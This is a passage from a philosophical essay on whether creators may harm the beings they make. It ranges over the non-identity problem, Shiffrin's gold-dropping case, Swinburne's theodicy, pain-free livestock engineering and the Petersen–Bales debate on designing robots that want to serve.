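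The *non-identity problem* challenges the obvious complaint that the couple have made things terrible for their child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that who gets born depends on which egg and sperm meet, and even a tiny delay would probably change that. If the couple had turned down the contract and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have had a different child. The slave can't say that he would have been better off if they had refused, because he would never have lived. Parfit described a common belief about ethics as the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that is right, and the contract wasn't bad for the child, it is hard to say what was wrong with signing it.

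David Boonin accepts that such choices aren't wrong. He thinks we condemn them because, in ordinary life, when someone is in a bad condition, another person has usually made them worse off, and we forget that these choices don't make the person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who understand the difference still think such choices are wrong.

Utilitarians can say that the world would have been better if the couple had produced a free child instead. This explains why the couple acted badly, but not why anyone would want to apologise to the slave. The explanation also wouldn't apply if the couple wanted a child only to sell it, because the alternative would then be no child at all.

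Another possibility is that the couple violated the child's rights without making him worse off. Archard (2004) argues in *Wrongful Life* that if I create a child knowing she will be unable to enjoy a right, I violate that right. On this view, if there is a right not to be a slave, the couple violated it.

Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive might waive such a right. There is also a counterexample. Suppose two slaves with no chance of escape have a child because they want a family. The child will be a slave, so on Archard's account they seem to violate his rights just as much as Kavka's couple do, but most people would hesitate to condemn them. The difference seems to be that Kavka's couple are using their child. Kavka proposed that it is wrong to treat the creation of a rational being merely as a means. This principle rules out what Kavka's couple did but not what the enslaved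 parents did. It also doesn't rule out creating a miserable being through carelessness.

### Creating and then hurting

None of these answers is clearly right, but the puzzle helps a defender of makers less than he might hope. The couple conceive a child under the contract and then, in a separate act nine months later, hand him over. If they refused to hand him over, the child would still exist, so he can say that they should have torn up the contract and kept him. Handing him over is therefore bad for him in the ordinary way, as it would be if they had conceived him with no plan to sell him.

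The wealthy man has even less of an excuse, because he could free the slave any day and the slave would be better off. If he whips the slave, the slave has the same complaint as any other victim, since the whipping didn't bring him into existence. The non-identity problem therefore makes it hard to explain what was wrong with conceiving the child, but it doesn't excuse what anyone did to the child afterwards.

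Lem's story has the same structure, with Trurl in the place of the couple and Excelsius in the place of the buyer. Even if Trurl did his little subjects no harm by creating them, since they wouldn't otherwise have existed, that wouldn't justify giving them to a tyrant or anything the tyrant did to them.

Sometimes a maker can't create a creature without hurting it, because the suffering is part of the creature's nature. A breeder who likes flat faces may produce a dog that struggles to breathe all its life. If he had chosen different parents, he would have bred a different dog, so a better choice would not have made this dog better off. The puzzle does apply here, and it also applies to the farmer in the earlier cases if he raises birds of a breed that grows too fast for its legs, though not to his decision to crowd them into a shed.

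An engineer may find it harder to use this excuse. Which dog or child comes into existence depends on a particular egg and sperm, but a machine's identity may not depend on its origins in the same way. If an engineer has built a robot and is about to switch it on, he can turn down its sensitivity to pain, and it seems natural to say that the same robot will then have a better life. If he leaves the sensitivity at its highest setting for his own amusement, he has made that robot worse off than it could have been. The excuse might still work for a change that would give the robot a completely different personality, since it is less clear that it would be the same robot.

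### Whether a benefit can pay for a harm

As a last resort, the defender can argue that the creature's life is good on the whole, so its maker has done it more good than harm. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects this kind of reasoning in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). In her main example, a rich man flies over an island and drops gold as a gift to the inhabitants. He tries not to hit anyone, but some of the gold injures a man on the ground. The injured man keeps the gold and may even be better off overall. Shiffrin says the rich man has still harmed him and owes him something for it.

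Most people accept that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to drag him out of a burning car. The man can't consent, but the rescuer is saving him from something worse. Shiffrin thinks it would be wrong to break the same man's arm to give him a better memory than anyone needs, even if the memory benefits him more than the broken arm harms him. She calls such gifts *pure benefits*, because a person who goes without them isn't harmed. She thinks preventing a greater harm can justify hurting someone who hasn't consented, but conferring a pure benefit can't.

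She then applies this to creating people. Nobody is worse off for never existing, so existence is a pure benefit. But it comes with pain, grief and death, which the new person didn't agree to and can't easily escape. Creating someone is therefore more like dropping the gold than like pulling him out of the car.

This seems to condemn all parents. Shiffrin thinks that having children is morally risky and that parents may owe their children some compensation for the burdens of life, though she doesn't conclude that people should stop having children. Many people will find even this too strong. Parents often impose small harms for the sake of pure benefits, as when they drive a bored toddler three hours to the beach in a hot car. So the principle probably needs an exception for minor harms, which would require deciding how much harm is too much.

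Another objection is that someone whose life is as good as it could have been doesn't seem to have been harmed. Elizabeth Harman, who also thinks that creating a person can harm him, replies that pain and disease are bad for the person who has them, whatever the alternative was. Parfit would ask whether harm in this sense matters morally, since a surgeon who cuts someone open also causes it. But the maker lacks the surgeon's excuse of preventing something worse.

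A defender of parents can reject Shiffrin's conclusion about having children and still accept most of what she says about the gold. The rich man could at least say that he caused the injury by accident while being generous. If he landed the next day, found one of the people he had made rich, and broke her arm because he enjoyed it, he couldn't justify it by pointing to the gold, because she would have had the gold anyway. A maker who tortures his creature is in the same position, because the creature's life was already good and would have stayed good without the torture.

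### What makers owe

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) suggests that making a creature matters morally, even if it doesn't give the maker a licence to hurt it. Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature and abandons it in disgust. When they meet again, the creature tells Victor that it ought to have been his Adam, and that he owes it more justice and affection than he owes anyone else because he made it.

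Shelley put lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost* on the title page of *Frankenstein*, in which Adam asks whether he ever requested his Maker to mould him out of clay. His complaint is much like the one Paul wouldn't allow the pot to make, but Adam goes on to answer it himself. He imagines his own son saying he never asked to be born, and thinks this wouldn't excuse the son's disobedience. He adds that he would have fathered the son by natural necessity, whereas God made Adam by choice, so God has the stronger claim to obedience.

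Schwitzgebel and Garza draw the opposite conclusion from the maker's choice. They argue that someone who deliberately creates a being that can suffer takes on responsibility for its welfare, and must support it or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They compare this duty to what an employer owes an employee, a parent owes a child, and a god owes its creatures. The employer comparison is usually too weak, they think, since an employee had a life before taking the job. The parent comparison fits better when the creature depends on its maker and the maker helps to shape it.

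A designer is in one respect more responsible than a parent, because he might be able to set his creature's usual level of happiness, which parents can't do for a child. If he gives it a gloomy temperament to save himself a little work, he is responsible for the unhappiness that results. If he runs a simulated world whose inhabitants are conscious, he can send them disasters, bring back their dead or restore the world to an earlier state. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that he would literally be their god, and would probably have a god's duty to make sure that they don't suffer needlessly.

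These duties may not come from having made the creature. A newborn needs someone to look after it, and its parents are usually best placed to do so. If they die and a neighbour adopts the baby, she owes it just as much as they did. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow for this, since they think similar duties fall on someone who buys a creature and switches it on, or who takes over its care.

Still, makers seem to owe something that later carers don't. Suppose two people walk past a hungry stray dog, and one has never seen it before, while the other bred it, got bored with it and left it there last week. Both have a reason to feed it, but the breeder also helped cause its hunger. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, use parental responsibility to explain why it can be wrong to have a child in extremely bad conditions. Because they ask what a responsible parent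 would do, they don't need to show that existing harms the child. Parental responsibility could also explain why it was wrong to sign Kavka's contract, since people who care about their future child don't agree to sell it.

So the farmer can't justify his animals' suffering on the grounds that he bred them and they owe him their lives. Unlike a stranger, he chose to bring them into a shed where they would suffer. A maker's responsibility does allow him to do some things that a stranger may not. A parent, for example, may make a child take foul-tasting medicine or go to bed early. But parents have this authority so that they can look after the child, and it doesn't entitle them to hurt him for their own purposes.

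### Ivan Karamazov and the rights of God

Many religious people believe God is an exception. He made everyone, and he allows terrible suffering he could prevent. In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his devout brother Alyosha why he can't accept this. He describes parents who torment their five-year-old daughter and lock her in a freezing outhouse all night. He also describes an eight-year-old serf boy who throws a stone and hurts the paw of a general's favourite dog. The general has the boy stripped and sets a pack of hounds on him in front of his mother.

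Ivan is willing to suppose that God exists, and that everyone will one day understand why these things had to happen and live in perfect harmony. His objection is that the harmony isn't worth one tortured child's tears. The boy's mother may forgive the general for what *she* suffered, but she has no right to forgive him for what the boy suffered. If harmony requires this, Ivan says, he respectfully returns his ticket. He then asks Alyosha whether he would build a world in which everyone was finally happy if he had to torture one small child to do it. Alyosha quietly says that he wouldn't. But he adds that Christ can forgive everything, because he gave his own innocent blood for everyone.

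Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, defends God in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998). He argues that some great goods, such as free choices that really matter, are impossible unless people can hurt one another. But he sees that this isn't enough. A stranger who let a child suffer for the sake of some greater good would usually have no right to do so, however great the good was. Swinburne therefore has to show that God has a right that strangers lack, and he starts from parents:

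1. A father may let his younger son suffer a little for the good of the boy and his brother, although a stranger may not.
2. He has this right because he is partly responsible for the boy's existence and has fed and educated him.
3. God is responsible for everyone's existence to a far greater degree than any parent is.
4. So God has the right to let people suffer far more than a parent may, as long as he does each of them more good than harm.

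Swinburne thinks that if someone's life on earth is bad on balance, God would have to make it up to them after death. He also thinks being of use is good for a person, so someone whose suffering makes a great good possible gains something by it.

Swinburne's argument is a more careful version of the argument from debt. It requires a good purpose as well as a benefit to the creature, so it doesn't support a maker who hurts his creatures for fun. A human maker could rarely meet these conditions, since he can't promise compensation after death and seldom knows that there is no gentler way to achieve his purpose.

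Swinburne's step from parents to God is weak. If a father's right to let his son suffer came from how much he had given him, a father who had given more would be entitled to allow more suffering. But a rich father who pays for riding lessons and a good school has no right to let his son suffer more than a poor father does. A parent's authority seems to depend on what the child needs, which would explain why it shrinks as the child grows up, even though the parents have given him far more by then. Swinburne could reply that no human parent gives enough for the comparison to be a fair test, but then the father's case can't be evidence for God's right either.

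Some people think it is good in itself to do the will of the being who made us. Nozick remarks that presumably nobody would think so if it turned out that a superpowerful child from another galaxy had created us for its amusement. Such a child would have made us just as completely as God is supposed to have. If we would owe the child nothing, any authority God has must come mainly from his goodness or wisdom, not from having made us.

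Nozick also considers whether beings far above us might be entitled to sacrifice us, as many people think we are entitled to sacrifice animals. He imagines visitors who go through fourteen more stages of moral development beyond the highest that humans reach, and who assure us they can see that sacrificing us is permissible. We couldn't follow their reasoning, so we couldn't easily prove them wrong. But we also couldn't tell them apart from visitors who were just clever and selfish.

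Ivan would not be satisfied even if God were good and the serf boy later said that it had all been worth it. Swinburne could take the boy's answer as a sign that God had treated him well overall. But a man can be glad to have the gold that was dropped on him and still think that nobody had the right to drop it. Similarly, the boy's later gratitude might settle whether he has forgiven God, but it wouldn't show that God was entitled to count on that gratitude while the hounds were chasing him.

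## Beings designed not to suffer, or to welcome their treatment

Usually the only way to stop hurting a creature is to treat it differently, but a designer can instead change the creature so that the treatment no longer hurts it or so that it no longer objects. An engineer about to switch on a robot can turn down its sensitivity to pain, and it would be unkind not to. If a pig farmer did the same by altering his pigs' genes, then kept them in the same cramped crates, they would suffer less than ordinary pigs, yet many people find the idea chilling.

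### Blind chickens and pigs that don't mind pain

Chickens in crowded sheds peck and injure one another. Blind chickens may cope with crowding better than sighted ones, so a farmer might reduce suffering by breeding birds that can't see. Most people feel this would be wrong. Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, finds that attempts to justify this feeling philosophically have relied on fallacies or assumed what they set out to prove.

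In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, Shriver (2009) makes the more ambitious proposal that farmers replace their animals with ones that don't find pain unpleasant. This relies on evidence that the brain handles where a pain is and what it feels like separately from how much one minds it, much as in Dennett's chart. The first depends mainly on the somatosensory cortex, and the second mainly on the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. One patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex felt something vaguely unpleasant but couldn't say where it was or what it was like. By contrast, patients with damage to the anterior cingulate report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, like Carruthers's patients on morphine.

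Animals can't report this, so researchers watch which places they avoid. If a rat in a dark chamber keeps feeling pain in a sore paw, it comes to prefer a light chamber. After researchers damage its anterior cingulate, the rat still pulls its paw away but no longer comes to prefer the light chamber.

Two research groups have produced similar effects in mice by removing genes. One group's mice lacked the enzymes AC1 and AC8. They reacted normally to a hot plate, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the sore paw much less than other mice over the next few hours. The licking returned when the researchers injected the anterior cingulate with a drug that made up for the missing enzymes. The other group bred mice without a small protein called P311. These mice had normal sensitivity to heat and pressure, but they didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received formalin.

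This evidence is suggestive, but a mouse that goes back to the place where it was hurt may have minded the pain and failed to learn from it. Also, the AC1 and AC8 change affects only lasting pain. Shriver admits that both changes might fail in pigs or cows, though he thinks that if these genes don't help, others probably will.

### Why the suffering view seems bound to approve

Suppose the change does work. The pig in the crate still damages its joints, but the damage no longer distresses it. If cruelty is wrong because of the suffering it causes, it is hard to see how removing the suffering could make things worse.

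Shriver argues that we should prevent unnecessary suffering, that factory farms cause a huge amount of it, and that most people won't give up meat. Americans ate 190 pounds of meat each in 1975, the year Singer published *Animal Liberation*, and 222 pounds each in 2007. Shriver would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, but if they won't, he thinks they should at least eat animals that suffer less.

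Such animals would also satisfy what the philosopher Bernard Rollin calls the principle of conservation of welfare in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture* (1996). In the 1995 wording quoted in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* (Shriver, 2020), engineered animals should suffer no more than their parent stock did. The rule forbids a pig that grows faster but has painful legs, but it allows the blind chicken if blindness really does make crowding easier to bear.

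The rule compares one animal with another, so it doesn't limit how many animals a farmer may keep. Suppose each of 10,000 sighted hens in a shed suffers 10 units, and blind hens would each suffer only 6 even if the farmer packed in twice as many. If he switches to 20,000 blind hens, every bird is better off than its parents were, but total suffering rises from 100,000 units to 120,000. Utilitarians should therefore want a limit on the number of animals too.

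The rule also takes the parents' suffering as its baseline, however terrible it was.

### What the animal loses

Perhaps the blind chicken has lost something even if it suffers less, but the dairy cow is a more disturbing case. Farmers take her calf away about once a year to keep her producing milk, and she shows signs of distress. Shriver cites studies in which mother mammals stopped responding to their young's cries after researchers destroyed the anterior cingulate. So the change that spares a cow pain might also spare her this distress, by making her indifferent to her calf.

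A defender of the suffering view can say that on a dairy farm, a cow's attachment to her calf brings her little except distress. In a field with her calf, it would also bring her pleasure, so anyone who counts pleasure as well as suffering can prefer the field to a dairy farm, whether or not the farm's cows have been bred to be indifferent to their calves. But someone who thinks that caring for a calf is good for a cow whether or not she enjoys it will say that the indifferent cow is worse off. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) point out that we may be unable to say whether such breeding improves animals' welfare until people agree on what welfare is.

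In *Beyond Welfare*, Ortiz argues that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to engineer it so that it can't develop the normal functions of its species, even if its welfare would improve. She allows that other reasons can outweigh this one, and she rejects the claim that losing a capacity always makes an animal worse off.

Farmers commonly burn the horn buds off calves, and breeding cattle without horns spares them that pain. Growing horns is a normal function of many cattle, but few people think hornless cattle have lost their dignity. Ortiz can reply that sight matters more to a chicken than horns do to a cow. That seems true, but the obvious explanation is that sight contributes more to the chicken's welfare, and her objection was not supposed to depend on welfare.

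A steak grown from cells in a laboratory has none of a cow's capacities, and nobody thinks it has been wronged. Shriver would prefer such meat to his own proposal because it would remove any doubt about suffering. If the pain-free pig troubles us more than the steak does, that is probably because the pig may still be bored or frightened, and may still want to turn round. Shriver accepts that fear and depression might remain in such an animal. Kammerer would add that the pig's wish to turn round matters morally even if the pig feels nothing when it can't.

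### Changing the animal instead of the farm

People may also be objecting to the farmer's attitude. His shed makes chickens miserable, but he treats the chickens as the problem because a bigger shed would cost more. If a blind strain appeared by chance and he gave the birds a safe home, few people would object.

This is a fair criticism of him, but it isn't a reason to keep sighted hens in the same shed instead. A farmer who does that has the same attitude and causes more pain.

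The criticism has more force if the farmer could change the shed. *Letters on Shriver* (2010) reprints a letter to a newspaper that had published Shriver's proposal. The letter says that keeping cats or dogs as farmers keep sows and hens could lead to prosecution, and that Americans were just beginning to agree on better conditions when Shriver suggested changing the animals' ability to feel pain instead. It predicts that even worse treatment would become acceptable. *knock out meat continued* (2009), a post on the philosopher Jean Kazez's blog, says that handlers will probably be rougher with the new animals if they learn that the animals feel less pain, even if they know that the animals still feel some.

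Such worries may explain the result of a survey described by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, in which vegetarians and members of the animal protection community strongly opposed developing pain-free animals for laboratories. They may have feared that painless experiments would go on for ever.

Shriver answers that reform isn't coming, or not soon enough. He replies similarly to Regan's followers, who think that farming violates animals' rights whether or not it hurts them. If people are going to violate those rights anyway, he argues, it is better that they do it without causing suffering.

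That is a good argument for someone advising a government that can't close the farms, but a poor one for the farmer, who could stop farming the animals this way. He is like a man who decides to anaesthetise someone because he is going to hit him anyway, and ignores the option of not hitting him. According to The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009), Singer similarly thought that pain-free animals would answer one objection to intensive farming but wouldn't make it acceptable on their own.

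Rollin thought it could be permissible to change an animal's *telos*, meaning its nature and the needs that come with it, if the change didn't harm its welfare. Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, agrees that a pragmatic concern for welfare might lead to this view, but thinks it leaves out some important harms. He connects the question with preference adaptation, in which people stop wanting what they can't get. A prisoner who no longer wants to go outside has one less frustration, but few people would say this makes up for being locked in. A designer could go further and make a prisoner who had never wanted to go outside, or one who loved his cell.

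### An animal that wants to be eaten

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), diners meet a large animal bred to want to be eaten and able to tell them so. Arthur says it is heartless to eat an animal that is inviting him to. His companion Zaphod replies that it is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur says that isn't the point, then wonders whether it is, and decides not to think about it.

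Zaphod is right that eating an animal that wants to be eaten is better than eating one that doesn't, if the two are otherwise alike. But that doesn't show Arthur why anyone needed to create an animal that wanted to die for his dinner. The pain-free pig at least has no opinion about being eaten, whereas Adams's animal was given the opinion that suits the restaurant.

### Petersen's defence of willing servants

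The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks Adams's animal is probably going too far. But he defends making artificial people who want to do work that human beings dislike. Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to order at the push of a button. He starts with a button that few would condemn and asks where the wrong comes in:

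1. The first button makes a baby from a couple's DNA, much as they might have had one anyway.
2. Another makes a robot with the same kind of mind. What a person is made of doesn't matter morally.
3. Another makes someone who loves mathematics or dislikes tobacco. Parents already try to produce such people by bringing them up well.
4. Another makes someone who loves helping others.
5. The last makes someone who loves one kind of help, such as doing laundry.

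Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, doesn't think that a robot designed to love doing laundry is a slave, because it isn't working against its will. He compares it to retrievers, which people bred to fetch. The dogs plainly want to fetch, and it would be unkind to stop them. Petersen adds that the robot would have to be free to leave. A family that had paid for it would have no right to get it back, any more than parents own a baby because they paid the obstetrician. If the robot reasoned its way out of loving laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. If there were nothing to wash, Petersen says, we would have to give the robot some unnecessarily dirty clothes.

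Petersen doubts that a life of laundry is worse than a life of friendship and philosophy for someone who prefers laundry after trying both. Even if it is worse, he thinks there is nothing wrong with adding a happy but limited life to the world. Otherwise, the world would get slightly worse whenever a dolphin was born. The non-identity problem supports his view, because a robot that loved sculpture instead would probably have been a different robot.

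Petersen still thinks it would be wrong to make someone who was bound to be miserable, who wanted to hurt people, or who craved tasks that would endanger them. He admits he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something is wrong with the other buttons too. He doesn't give this feeling much weight, because people have so often felt uneasy about those who were merely different from them.

### Manipulation and self-respect

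The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski grants that making willing servants could do more good than harm, and that on some accounts of autonomy they would be fully autonomous. But he objects to their makers' attitude, arguing that someone who gives a being its desires so that it will serve him shows something like the vice of manipulativeness, as would someone who flashed subliminal messages at people to make them want to work for him. Chomanski still thinks criminal law should not forbid making such servants, except perhaps extremely servile ones.

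Manipulating people usually means bypassing their judgment, but the servant had no judgment to bypass before it existed. Any designer must either give a new being some desires or leave its desires to chance. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?* (2024) addresses the wider question of how anyone should design an artificial person.

Whether giving someone a desire is manipulative plausibly depends on whom the desire is meant to benefit. Parents who teach their daughter to love the violin because it may make her happy aren't manipulating her. They probably are if they do it so that she will play for free in the family restaurant, even if she grows up to enjoy it just as much. But people often have mixed motives, and a designer might make a robot that loves doing laundry both to get clean shirts and to make the robot happy.

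Schwitzgebel and Garza returned to artificial beings in a 2020 paper on how to design them. They imagine a space probe with a mind like ours, built to fly gladly into the sun to collect data. They think designers should give such beings enough self-respect to recognise their own worth, and leave them free to question the values they started with. A being that will die for someone's minor convenience doesn't seem to grasp that it matters as much as that person does.

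Petersen could agree about the probe, since it craves something that will kill it. It also isn't obvious that the probe lacks self-respect. A human astronaut might give her life for a discovery she thought was important enough to die for, and we might admire her. But she would have decided that while caring about other things, such as seeing her children again.

### Bales's argument from autonomy

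The probe's design is easy to object to because the probe dies. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues against making even a servant that is safe, happy and free to leave. His servant is about as intelligent as a human, never has to do anything immoral, and has wanted to serve since it first existed. All its desires are connected with serving.

Bales thinks the servant's autonomy, or ability to govern itself, is impaired in two ways. The first concerns what it wants. It vacuums because someone else wants a clean room and cooks because someone else wants to eat. He compares it with a woman described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She may be content, but she seems to give her own wishes no weight. She must still have some wishes of her own, though, and the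 servant has none.

This objection doesn't apply to Petersen's laundry robot because, as Bales recognises, a robot that loves clean shirts for their own sake isn't checking what anyone else wants. He therefore needs his second argument, which concerns where the robot's desires came from. Its makers gave it those desires for their own benefit. Bales thinks that treating someone's will as a tool in this way is disrespectful and impairs that person's autonomy, whatever the desires are.

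Petersen replies that nobody chooses the desires they start with. Evolution made people enjoy food and sex, and parents try to make their children enjoy reading. He imagines that millions of years of natural selection produce people who love art far more than we do. The Person-o-Matic could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them. It would be odd if the original were free and the duplicate weren't.

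Bales answers with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is happy doing less, until the dean has her hypnotised so that she thinks like Ann. Ann and Beth now have much the same values, but only Ann's seem to be her own. So two people can be alike and still differ in autonomy because of their histories.

The example shows that history can matter, but the servant's history may not matter in the same way, because Beth had values of her own for the dean to override. Petersen agrees that it would be wrong to override the values of someone who already exists in this way.

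Bales also uses Mele's idea of desires that a person is practically unable to shed. Nobody can easily stop wanting food, but people want many other things and can change their minds about most of them. The servant has one overriding desire and nothing that might lead it to reconsider. This is a better objection than the one about origins. Parents on small farms have often wanted children partly for their help, and brought them up to be proud of the work. A son raised this way may still govern his own life if he also has friends, opinions and a realistic chance of moving to the city.

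If that is right, Petersen and Bales disagree less than they first appear to. Petersen suggests that a robot might do laundry until it had had enough and then turn to Shakespeare for a while. Bales says that making sure a being serves people to some extent needn't impair its autonomy. He doesn't condemn breeding retrievers either, since they have plenty of desires that have nothing to do with us. They still disagree about a robot that wants only to do laundry, though each ends by admitting that he may be wrong.

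### What designed consent can do

People usually ask for consent for two reasons. First, consent is evidence of what is good for the person, since a patient who agrees to an operation probably expects it to leave him better off. Second, the patient's body is his own, so his agreement can make it permissible to cut him open even if he is mistaken about what is good for him.

If a robot is designed to consent to its work, its consent can still be evidence that the work isn't bad for it. If it really enjoys folding shirts, folding them isn't bad for it as it might be for a bored human. But someone who can make a robot that loves laundry could also make one that hates it and says otherwise, so we would need to know more than what it tells us. The robot's consent is less able to give permission if the person who wants the work done also chose its answer.

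Whether this matters depends on why the treatment would be wrong without consent. Making an unwilling person fold shirts all day is wrong because he is bored and would rather be elsewhere. If the robot is neither bored nor unwilling, that reason doesn't apply. In other cases the treatment is still wrong, and consent only makes the wrong harder to see. The retired Latin teacher's smile doesn't excuse the carers who mock her, and it would excuse them even less if they had drugged her to make her smile. Likewise, a being whose maker programmed it to agree to torture, but which still feels the agony, is as badly off as any other victim.

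The designer of Adams's animal is responsible for much of the wrong done to it. Killing the animal deprives it of the rest of its life. If it cares about nothing except being eaten, that loss may be small, but only because the designer, not the diner, arranged for its future to be worth so little to it.

If Arthur refuses to eat the animal, he frustrates the one thing it wants, but if he orders it, he pays the restaurant to breed another. He can sensibly refuse in order to avoid funding that breeding, even if eating the animal in front of him wouldn't wrong it.

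### How the three views judge these beings

| Case | Cruelty is wrong because of suffering | Cruelty is wrong because of the agent | A victim can have claims without feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain-free pigs in crates | Better than ordinary pigs in the same crates, if fear and boredom don't increase | Callous, if the farmer only wants to avoid paying for better conditions | Still wrong if the pigs want to move and can't |
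| The animal that wants to be eaten | No objection to a painless death, unless lost pleasure counts too | The breeder treats a mind as a sales technique | The animal may have a claim against whoever gave it the wish |
| The robot that loves laundry | Permissible, and perhaps good | Manipulative, on Chomanski's account | Its maker wrongs it, if Bales is right about autonomy |

The suffering view is the most permissive about all three, but its defenders don't have to consider them ideal. A pig that enjoys rooting in a field has a better life than one that feels little in a crate, and someone who cares about suffering will usually care about enjoyment too. Defenders can also point out that many such proposals will fail in practice. The pigs may be frightened, or the robot may be miserable in a way nobody thought to check.

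On the agent-based view, it is hard to say which vice is involved. A sadist would not want these beings. Trurl could have filled his box with subjects who enjoyed martial law, but they would have bored King Excelsius. People who buy pain-free pork or use willing servants mostly want cheap meat or help with chores, so if they are cruel at all, their cruelty is the kind Regan calls brutal, which consists in being unmoved by suffering. Even that is doubtful of a farmer who pays to spare his pigs pain, though he may do it less from pity than for the market advantage that Shriver thinks pain-free meat might give some companies.
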